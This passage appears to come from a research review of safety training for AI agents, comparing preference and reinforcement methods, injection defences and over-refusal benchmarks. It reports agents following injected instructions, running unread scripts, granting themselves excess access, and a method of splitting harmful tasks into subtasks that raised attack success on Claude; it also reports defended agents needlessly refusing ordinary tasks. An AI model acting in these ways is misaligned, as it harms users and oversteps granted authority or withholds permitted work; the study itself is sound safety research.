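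In about half the telecom runs, the agent used all 50 steps to look things up and never took an action. Such a failure can't be traced to any single turn. The same problem would arise in the folder example if the agent kept opening files without finishing.

Two of Tang's observations are more useful than the headline result. First, an earlier version was trained without the planning prompt that the agent saw in use, and it lowered the reward from 0.349 to 0.296. SafeBranch had a similar mismatch. Second, DPO tends to reduce the probability of both actions, but the deployed model made the preferred actions slightly more probable, with an average margin of 2.83. Choosing by margin alone would have favoured a worse configuration, which reached 5.05 but made the preferred actions less probable and lost much of its ability in airlines and retail.

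### How accurately the methods find the pivotal step

Li and colleagues' ablation gives a rough measure of how well a judge finds decisive steps. They trained three versions:

| Selection of pairs | Pairs | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores only | 4,126 | 43.6 |
| Completed runs only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Both | 671 | 49.5 |

Only 671 of the 4,126 pairs that the judge favoured, or 16%, led the agent to complete the task. The judge also missed about two-thirds of the alternatives that worked, assuming all three versions used the same failed runs. Removing the unverified pairs raised accuracy by about six points, even though it left far fewer pairs for training.

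According to the paper, the method needs supervision at only 16% of trajectory steps. But 671 out of 4,126 is also about 16%, so the figure may be the share of the judge's candidates that survived the check. If so, the share of all steps would be even smaller.

Completing the task doesn't prove that the replacement made the difference, because the agent's behaviour is partly random. Suppose an agent that failed once would succeed 20% of the time if it tried again from the same step. Five alternatives that make no difference would then produce at least one success 67% of the time. To rule this out, the trainer would also have to rerun the original action several times and compare the success rates.

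Tang's correctness filter shows how often a simpler rule selects bad pairs. It uses the benchmark's own labels to discard a pair if the successful run had already made an error or if the supposedly bad action was correct. It removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airlines, 14% in telecoms and 12% in banking. Two runs can diverge over something harmless, such as which order to look up first, and the real mistake may come much later.

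The judge's ability also matters. When GPT-4.1 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for verified critical steps, accuracy on the easiest GAIA questions fell from 61.5% to 53.3%. A more direct test of any weighting scheme would check whether an independent judge picks the most heavily penalised step as the decisive one. Agreement between two models would still be weaker evidence than a controlled rerun.

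### Combining trajectories, groups of steps and single decisions

For behaviour that spreads over several steps, such as archiving the folder and then mailing it, Gao and colleagues add an intermediate unit, the action group, in their method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL). Its loss has four parts with equal coefficients:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}.$$

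The imitation term trains the agent to copy expert runs, and the trajectory term is ordinary trajectory-level DPO. The step term compares everything that follows a shared starting point in both runs. The group term also starts from a shared point, but compares only a short stretch of the expert's actions with an equally long stretch of the agent's. Equal lengths avoid the imbalance that made training collapse in the social-dialogue experiments.

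GPT-4o can divide the expert run into meaningful subtasks, such as finding an object and then cleaning it. Gao and colleagues also tried simpler divisions. Training begins with short groups in which the expert did much better than the agent, and later adds longer groups in which the difference is smaller. The table gives average scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5 over three sets of tasks (household chores simulated in text, online shopping and database queries).

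| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL, three equal groups per run | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| HPL, groups of three steps | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

The comparison between ETO and IPR fills part of a gap that the SafeBranch experiment left. Gao and colleagues use IPR to compare runs that continue from a shared point, with all later steps counted in the loss. It does almost no better than ETO, which compares separately generated runs. Sharing the context may therefore help little if routine steps afterwards still dominate the loss. On GAIA, however, IPR beat ETO by almost six points, so the benefit may depend on the task.

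Gao and colleagues removed each of the three DPO terms in turn when training the 7B model. All three contributed, and removing the group term lowered the score most on every benchmark. The order of the training examples also accounts for much of the gain. Without the easy-to-hard schedule, the average score fell from 67.8 to 65.3 for the 7B model and from 58.7 to 57.6 for the 1.5B model. The 7B model's 2.5-point drop is more than half of HPL's lead over IPR.

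They also give a proof that groups of a suitable length greatly reduce the noise in training while adding little bias. Its formula is a poor guide to group length in these tasks. With a discount of 0.9, the $\beta$ of 0.3 used for the household tasks, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives a group length of 39 steps, but the household tasks end after 30. The experiments are therefore better evidence for groups than the proof.

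Generating group-level data takes less computation than generating step-level data. On the household tasks, the group-level data took around 200,000 model calls, while the step-level data for IPR took about 750,000. ETO needed only about 30,000.

### Shrinking credit when later chance dominates

Methods that score a step by what happened afterwards can score it too low because of bad luck or too high because of a later recovery. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent shopping for meat snacks that correctly selects the "three meat" flavour on the same page in two runs. It finishes one run in 8 steps, but looks through more search results in the other and finishes in 23. GiGPO, a comparison method in *StepSafe*, discounts later success, so it gives the same correct click a credit of +3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

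AdaStep keeps GiGPO's two sources of credit but changes how it combines them. An action's total credit is

$$A=A_E+w(s)\,A_S,\qquad w(s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_a[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)}.$$

$A_E$ is the usual GRPO credit for the whole run, and $A_S$ compares the discounted return $R$ after state $s$ with the average return of other runs from that state. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$. The weight is the share of variation in the returns that comes from the choice of action. For the snack example, the credits become +1.07 and +0.35.

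In a small example, eight runs reach the same page. Four choose action A, and three of them succeed. The other four choose B, and one succeeds. The total variance is 0.25, and the variance among runs with the same action is 0.1875, so $w=1-0.1875/0.25=0.25$. For a successful run that chose A, AdaStep scales the local credit from +0.5 (before any normalisation) to +0.125. For a failed run that chose A, it scales the credit from −0.5 to −0.125. If all four A runs had succeeded and all four B runs had failed, the weight would have been 1.

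The rule reduces errors in individual credits but also weakens the useful signal. In this case, the average local credit for A falls from 0.25, which matches the observed advantage, to 0.0625. Averaging the returns of runs that took the same action would reduce the noise without weakening the signal, if enough runs took it.

AdaStep did better than GiGPO in every comparison across three models and three sets of tasks, by 0.5 to 9.4 points, averaged over three training runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, success on the shopping tasks rose from 77.6% to 82.4%. AdaStep also beat every fixed weight that Wang and colleagues tried on the shopping and household tasks.

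Part of that success depends on how the method handles states with too little data to estimate the weight. The formula needs at least two actions and at least two returns for each action. The standard version gives states that don't meet this condition a weight of 1. Giving them the average weight of the other states instead lowered success on the shopping tasks to 77.0%, slightly below GiGPO, so shrinking all doubtful credit is evidently not a safe default.

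### When an unsafe step does not change the outcome

All four agent methods target actions that affect task success, and an unsafe action often doesn't. If the assistant sorts the folder but also e-mails it out, verified critical step optimisation skips the run because the task succeeded. Tang's method may have no pair of successful and failed runs to compare. HPL's estimated reward is the same with and without the e-mail, and AdaStep's weight at the decision to send it is zero. When an unsafe shortcut helps the agent finish, as in Uyar's scenarios with falsified records, these methods would train the agent to take it.

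A trainer can avoid this by changing the definition of success. A run on a legitimate task would count only if the agent finished the task without breaking a safety condition, and a run on a harmful request would count only if the agent refused. Letting the agent continue after a replacement action should then be useful for safety training. Requiring a completed safe run would also test SafeBranch's pairs more strictly than a judge's approval does, because it would catch a repair that removes one hazard but leads the agent into another.

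Rare harms are harder to handle. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions. One leads to a leak in 5% of the runs where it is chosen, the other never does, and every run without a leak succeeds. Almost all the variation in outcomes is then due to chance, so AdaStep's weight is about 0.026, which would remove 97% of the local credit at the only step that matters for safety. It would be better to penalise the risky action whether or not a leak follows, but someone would have to recognise it as risky.

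The chat results carry over less directly. Weighting "cannot" strengthens the wording of a refusal, but Cartagena and Teixeira's runs show that an agent can refuse in its text and still make the forbidden tool call. For an agent, the extra weight would need to be on the choice of tool and its arguments. Training a model to recover from a bad start seems more promising, since it provided most of the protection against prefilling attacks before Zhao and colleagues added any weights. An equivalent training example for the folder task would begin with the archive already packed and teach the assistant not to send it.

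## Measurements of over-refusal and lost task completion

Safety training usually makes an agent less willing to act, so it skips some actions the user wanted. Studies so far disagree about how much useful work is lost. SafeTrajGuard left its phone agent's completion rate unchanged, while the completion rate of SafeBranch's household agents fell by about nine percentage points. Plaut's safety training lowered helpfulness. MOSAIC made Phi-4 refuse fewer benign tasks but follow more injected instructions. The results differ partly because the studies count different kinds of lost work.

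### Three ways to lose useful work

An agent can refuse a legitimate task at the start, or begin it and stop early, for example because a document mentions a password. It can also continue without refusing but get less done, by skipping parts of the task, writing tool calls that the system can't parse, or reopening the same files until it reaches its step limit. A judge that looks for refusals will catch the first kind of loss and most of the second, but not the third.

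The figures in this table are invented. Each agent faces 100 attempts to make it act unsafely and 100 legitimate tasks.

| Invented agent | Attack success | Over-refusal | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 2% | 80% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Opens files but never acts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selective | 10% | 4% | 78% |

No attacks succeed against the two useless agents, so ranking by attack success alone puts the selective agent third. The over-refusal rate identifies the agent that refuses everything, but not the one that never acts. Task completion identifies both, so attack success and task completion are the smallest useful set of measures. The over-refusal rate helps explain why completion fell.

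The legitimate tasks also need to resemble the dangerous ones. An agent that refuses every banking task will still do well on a test of spreadsheet formatting. AgentHarm includes benign counterparts to its openly harmful requests, but few tests have an equivalent for hazards that appear partway through a task.

### Refusing before anything has happened

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how much task completion falls when developers train agents to resist prompt injection. They tested SecAlign, a defence that uses DPO, on 97 AgentDojo tasks with a limit of ten steps. The tasks contained no real attacks, but each tool output had a 30% chance of including an attack-like phrase.

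| Model | Valid first action | Refusal at first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 96.9% | 1.0% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 97.9% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 1.0% |

The first-step refusals are the clearest evidence of over-refusal, because the agent had seen only its instructions and a harmless request. But they don't explain all of the lost work. The Llama agent refused 46 tasks at the first step and made a valid start on 51, but it completed 62, so it must have recovered from at least 11 of the refusals. The Mistral agent made a valid start on 52 tasks and completed one, so most of its losses came later, when the attack-like phrases could have contributed.

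The completion rate may overstate how many tasks the agent completed correctly. In every row of the results, completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100%, so no task is recorded as ending with a wrong answer. The rate probably counts runs that the agent declared finished within ten steps.

One of Li and Zhao's own results counts against their conclusion that defence training systematically destroys competence. Meta's version of SecAlign, which also uses DPO but gives untrusted text a separate role in the prompt, completed 85.6% of the tasks, one task fewer than the original Llama-3-8B. The comparison is inexact because Meta's version builds on Llama-3.1-8B, but it suggests that the damage depends on the data and the prompt format and is not inherent in DPO.

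They also gave the models 289 adversarial prompts and 61 harmless passages of technical documentation. The SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B refused 24.6% of the harmless passages, whereas the original refused none. It refused 26.7% of the adversarial prompts, down from 82.7% for the original. This drop does not necessarily mean that it handled those prompts worse, because refusal was the only response that counted as correct. Some of those prompts hide an instruction inside an ordinary task, and a model that ignored the instruction and did the task would have counted as a failure.

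### A few hundred pairs in favour of helping

The theory section suggested adding pairs in which the risky-looking action is the right one. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar approach for an assistant that answers questions from more than 80 financial advisers. The assistant, built on Qwen3-14B, uses 15 basic tools to look up portfolios and market data. It must not promise returns or recommend individual shares.

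After a round of GRPO, which punished clear breaches of the rules, Liu used DPO for the less obvious ones. Two compliance officers compared several answers to each of 2,500 sensitive questions, with a third settling disagreements, yielding 2,038 preference pairs. In one example, an adviser asks whether a client has made any large withdrawals. The model trained only with GRPO gives the amount and adds that the client may be losing confidence in the market. After DPO, it gives only the amount and the period. The compliant answer here still fully answers the question, so learning it does not require the model to refuse.

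The first version trained with DPO over-refused in 8% of cases. Liu then added about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer ranked above an overcautious one and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, and over-refusal fell to 1.5%. The final system broke the compliance rules in 0.8% of cases, compared with 12% before DPO.

Either change could have produced the improvement. The extra pairs train the model directly against unwarranted refusals. A higher $\beta$ keeps it closer to the model from before DPO, which presumably refused less. Liu does not report results for the two changes separately.

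The evidence has other limitations. Liu is the only author, lists no affiliation and reports results from a private system that outsiders can't check. The paper does not explain how it measured over-refusal. The pairs compare single responses, so they don't show whether 300 pairs would be enough for an agent that has to decide at step eight whether a file transfer is legitimate. But the remedy needs few resources and is easy to try with whole trajectories or branch pairs.

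### FATE: choosing repairs on four scores

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, consider task completion when choosing training examples. Their method, FATE, starts from the agent's own failed runs. The same model writes eight corrected trajectories based on the task, the failed run and feedback on what went wrong. For tasks in a simulated environment, the trainer resets the environment, runs each corrected trajectory and scores it from 0 to 1 for security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and valid use of tools.

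Suppose the assistant has mailed the folder to the outside address, and the model proposes four repairs. The scores are invented, but the minimums in the heading are those FATE uses for legitimate tasks under attack.

| Repair | Security (no minimum) | Usefulness (0.6) | No needless refusal (0.7) | Valid tool use (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sort the folder | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sort everything, but still send the e-mail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
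| Sort 28 of the 40 files, no e-mail | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort everything, no e-mail | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two repairs each miss at least one minimum. The third meets every minimum, but the fourth is at least as good on every score and better on one, so the trainer drops the third. The repairs that survive this comparison form the Pareto front. A trainer that scored only security would have rated the refusal as highly as the complete, safe run.

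If several repairs survive, the trainer ranks them by

$$r=\sum_{m} w_m z_m-\lambda\max_m w_m(1-z_m),$$

where $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$ and $w_m$ its weight. The second term penalises the largest weighted shortfall, so a repair can't easily make up for one bad score with three good ones. The model first learns to imitate the chosen repairs, then goes through a variant of GRPO that uses $r$ as the reward. These weights apply to objectives, not to steps, and every step of a repair gets the same credit.

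Yin and colleagues ran two rounds of this process and tested the agents on separate tasks from AgentDojo and AgentHarm. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B. Reflexion makes the agent write notes on its past failures. The tool filter and the injection detector are defences that operate while the agent runs.

| Method | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentHarm: harmful requests carried out | AgentHarm: harmful requests refused |
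|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.2 | 13.2 | 71.9 | 15.6 |
| Reflexion | 67.4 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 71.9 |
| Tool filter | 55.2 | 31.2 | – | – |
| Injection detector | 60.4 | 34.8 | – | – |
| Repairs chosen for security alone | 55.2 | 28.6 | 14.1 | 70.3 |
| FATE | 54.0 | 39.2 | 12.5 | 81.2 |

On benign tasks, success rose from 74.2% to 83.6% and needless refusal fell from 10.4% to 8.2%. If these figures are reliable, FATE made the agent safer and more useful.

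The most relevant comparison for the trade-off is with repairs chosen for security alone. Attack success is almost the same for both versions, but FATE completes 10.6 points more tasks under attack, a difference that attack success alone would barely show. FATE's extra completions (26.0 points) also nearly match the attacks it prevented (27.2 points), which suggests that the agent mostly carried on with the user's work after ignoring an injection.

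FATE lowered attack success from the untrained model's 81.2% to 54.0%, a relative reduction of 33.5%. The abstract overstates FATE's lead over other methods by presenting this as a reduction compared with strong baselines. The tool filter reached 55.2% without any training, 1.2 points higher than FATE.

Including task completion in the training signal improved the available combinations of security and completion, but this method did not remove the trade-off either. When Yin and colleagues gave security more weight in the ranking, attack success fell to 52.6% and completion under attack fell to 33.4%. When they gave usefulness more weight, attack success was 57.8% and completion under attack was 43.8%.

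Two details are reasons for caution. As printed, both training stages leave the failed run and the feedback in the prompt, although the agent won't see them in use. A similar mistake cut SafeBranch's safe completions by about half. The results are also unusually uniform. Completion under attack rose by between 25.8 and 26.2 points in all five model families, which come from different developers. An independent replication would be especially valuable.

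### How rarely agents stop when the request looks harmless

AgentDojo's injections are explicit commands to the agent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines less obvious dangers with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 handwritten tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The user's instruction always looks harmless, but the danger lies in the surroundings, such as a phishing site, or in what the task involves, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords.

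Each agent attempts every task three times, and a harmful outcome in any of them counts as a successful attack. Six open-weight agents had attack success rates above 90% on average and never explicitly refused. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate was 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus's was 48.0%.

Counting the worst of three attempts raises these rates. Opus caused harm at least once on 144 tasks and every time on 89 of them, so its rate for a single attempt was between 36% and 42%. The Claude models were also allowed only 15 steps per task, compared with 20 for the open models, which may have kept some harmful runs from finishing. The Claude figures describe deployed models from late 2025 and reflect everything that went into them, so they don't measure the effect of step weighting.

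When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the attack success rate fell substantially. The Claude models evidently can refuse, but they often do not when an instruction looks harmless. Their refusals almost always came at the first step and were extremely rare after the fifth, even though a pivotal step may come much later.

The failures had different causes. In the code injection tasks, both Claude models ran setup scripts without reading them because the project's instructions looked professional. In the harassment tasks, Opus read abusive messages and forwarded them anyway. Training on what to do after noticing a danger would not help with the scripts, because the agent never read them. The pivotal step there is the decision to run a script unread, so a useful preference pair would contrast that decision with opening the script first.

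Attacks on Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded more often when the work was split into subtasks. Ding and colleagues chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused at the first step when it worked alone, but had not refused when another model gave it the work in pieces. When they retested Sonnet with the original instructions, attacks succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks. When they replaced each instruction with the full list of subtasks, attacks succeeded on 79.1%.

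OS-BLIND also gives a real example of an agent that refuses too much. MirrorGuard, a defence that monitors an agent's reasoning and rewrites it when it detects a risk, lowered the attack success rate of the EvoCUA-8B agent to 16.0%, the lowest in the comparison. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary desktop tasks.

### SCOPE: completion multiplied by safety

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used OS-BLIND to test SCOPE, a desktop agent that they trained for both capability and safety. They define success on a legitimate task as a product:

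$$r(\tau)=r_c(\tau)\,r_s(\tau).$$

$r_c$ is the share of the task completed, from 0 to 1. The safety term $r_s$ is 0 if the agent triggers the hazard at any step, even if it later undoes the damage, and 1 otherwise. In the folder example, sorting everything safely scores 1 and sorting half of it safely scores 0.5. Sorting everything but also mailing the folder out scores 0, and so does refusing to sort it.

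The product therefore gives no credit for needless refusal, but it also gives refusing the same score as leaking. If every attempt in a GRPO group ended in a refusal or a leak, the agent would learn nothing from the group, even though refusing is clearly better than leaking. For a request that is harmful in itself, every response would either score 0 or earn credit for doing harm, so Kang and colleagues teach refusal of such requests separately.

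Their training data has three parts:

- 2,199 successful runs on ordinary desktop tasks.
- 460 runs in which the agent meets a hazard, such as a fake dialog box or a phishing page, avoids it and finishes the task. To make these tasks, they added a hazard to an ordinary task and kept the goal and the completion check the same.
- 81 refusals of harmful requests, or of tasks with no safe way to finish.

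The model, Qwen3.5-9B, first learns to imitate all three kinds of run, then trains with GRPO on 961 ordinary tasks without hazards. So in practice the product describes the goal and is used to filter the 460 hazard runs, but it isn't the reward in reinforcement learning.

The next table gives, in percent, the success rate on OSWorld, a standard test of desktop tasks, and the share of OS-BLIND tasks without a successful attack. The rows between the first and last show models trained only by imitation, all for the same number of steps.

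| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.80 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary runs only | 49.03 | 6.70 |
| Ordinary and hazard runs | 53.19 | 13.00 |
| Ordinary runs and refusals | 48.48 | 67.70 |
| Ordinary runs and extra refusals | 43.21 | 66.70 |
| All three | 49.72 | 66.30 |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.17 | 64.30 |

The 81 refusals make up only 3% of the data but account for most of the safety gain. The agent avoided 13% of attacks without them and about 66% with them, a difference of 160 tasks out of 300. A small number of good examples of stopping seems to improve safety substantially when the model has seen none during agent training.

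Replacing the hazard runs with more refusals did not improve safety, and it lowered OSWorld completion by 6.5 points compared with the full mixture. This supports teaching the agent how to continue safely as well as when to stop. But judging by the scores, OSWorld has about 360 tasks, so the standard error of the difference between two separately tested agents is about four points. The 6.5-point loss is therefore only suggestive, and the 1.2-point difference between the full mixture and the one without hazard runs could easily be chance.

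The later reinforcement learning raised completion by 4.5 points, but the agent avoided attacks on six fewer OS-BLIND tasks. Hahm and colleagues found much larger losses of safety after ordinary agent training. Their models had seen no safety examples in the agent format, whereas SCOPE first learned its refusals in that format. This may explain part of the difference, as may the very low learning rate Kang and colleagues used.

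It is less clear what the agent does when it avoids an attack, because OS-BLIND gives the same credit for finishing safely, refusing and failing through incompetence, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Because explicit refusals produced most of the gain, and the OS-BLIND instructions all look harmless, the agent probably refuses many of those tasks. Refusing is right on a phishing site, but excessive if the agent could have sent the document without the passwords. The OSWorld results rule out refusal on the scale of MirrorGuard's, but they provide little evidence about sensitive tasks. A better test would pair each OS-BLIND task with a harmless version, such as the same login on the bank's real site, and count how many of the harmless versions the agent completes.

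Kang and colleagues also combine the two rates into a harmonic mean, $H=2CA/(C+A)$, where $C$ is completion and $A$ is attack avoidance. An agent that refuses everything has $C=0$ and so scores zero. SCOPE's final version scores 58.8, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores 37.8 despite completing more OSWorld tasks (62.9%). The harmonic mean is a reasonable summary, but it gives completion and safety equal weight, which few users of a payroll system would want.

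### Whether refusal is the right target

All these measures record whether the agent refused, did harm or finished the task. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in a position paper, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, that this leaves out the main problem. In their view, refusal suits chatbots because the harm is in the text, and withholding the text prevents it. An agent's action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user granted, or when it follows an instruction from someone other than the user. The safe response is usually to do the task within the granted authority, but refusal rules this out because it blocks the whole action.

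They propose three separate conditions for an action $a$:

- Competence: $a$ accomplishes what the user intends.
- Restraint: $\text{auth}(a)\subseteq A$, meaning that the authority the action uses lies within the authority $A$ that the user granted.
- Resistance: $a$ does not obey a malicious request or an injected instruction.

Suppose two assistants sort the shared folder correctly, but one uses access to that folder only and the other gives itself access to the company's whole drive. Neither refuses, leaks anything or leaves the task unfinished, so they score the same on attack success and task completion and differ only in restraint. Li and Zhao cite their own earlier benchmark, in which models stayed within the least authority they needed on fewer than 15% of requests. One reason was that broad tools often require fewer details than narrow ones, which makes them easier to call.

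This is a good argument for measuring restraint separately and against making refusal the only goal of training, but not against preference training in general. Branch pairs can be labelled to favour access to one folder over access to the whole drive, just as SafeBranch's pairs favour turning off a fan over leaving it on.

Li and Zhao go further and claim that no training can make actions safe, because the model's input never shows how much authority the user granted. They want a separate program to check each action against a list of permissions. But the input often shows part of what the user authorised. A request to sort a folder doesn't authorise sending it to a stranger, and the text of the meeting notes reaches the model as a tool result, not as a message from the user. FATE's results, if they replicate, also show that training can help agents finish a task while ignoring an injection.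 An outside check is still valuable because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But someone has to write the permissions, which Li and Zhao list as an open problem for open-ended tasks.

Some of their evidence is also weaker than it sounds. They open with an example in which a retrieved document asks the agent to demonstrate a deletion feature by removing a user's account, and report that a defence-trained model complies in 78% of such attacks. The figure matches a result in *The Autonomy Tax* for StruQ, another defence against injection, on prompts that disguise a harmful request. That result measures the share of prompts the model did not refuse, rather than the share of accounts it deleted.

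The main reply to the objection is that some requests have no safe completion. If a user asks the assistant to send a colleague's private files to a stranger, the assistant has no narrower version of the task to carry out. Li and Zhao require all three conditions to hold at once, which no response to this request can achieve. Sending the files fails on resistance, and refusing fails on competence because the user intended to send them. SCOPE's product has the same gap, which Kang and colleagues fill by training and judging refusals of harmful requests separately.
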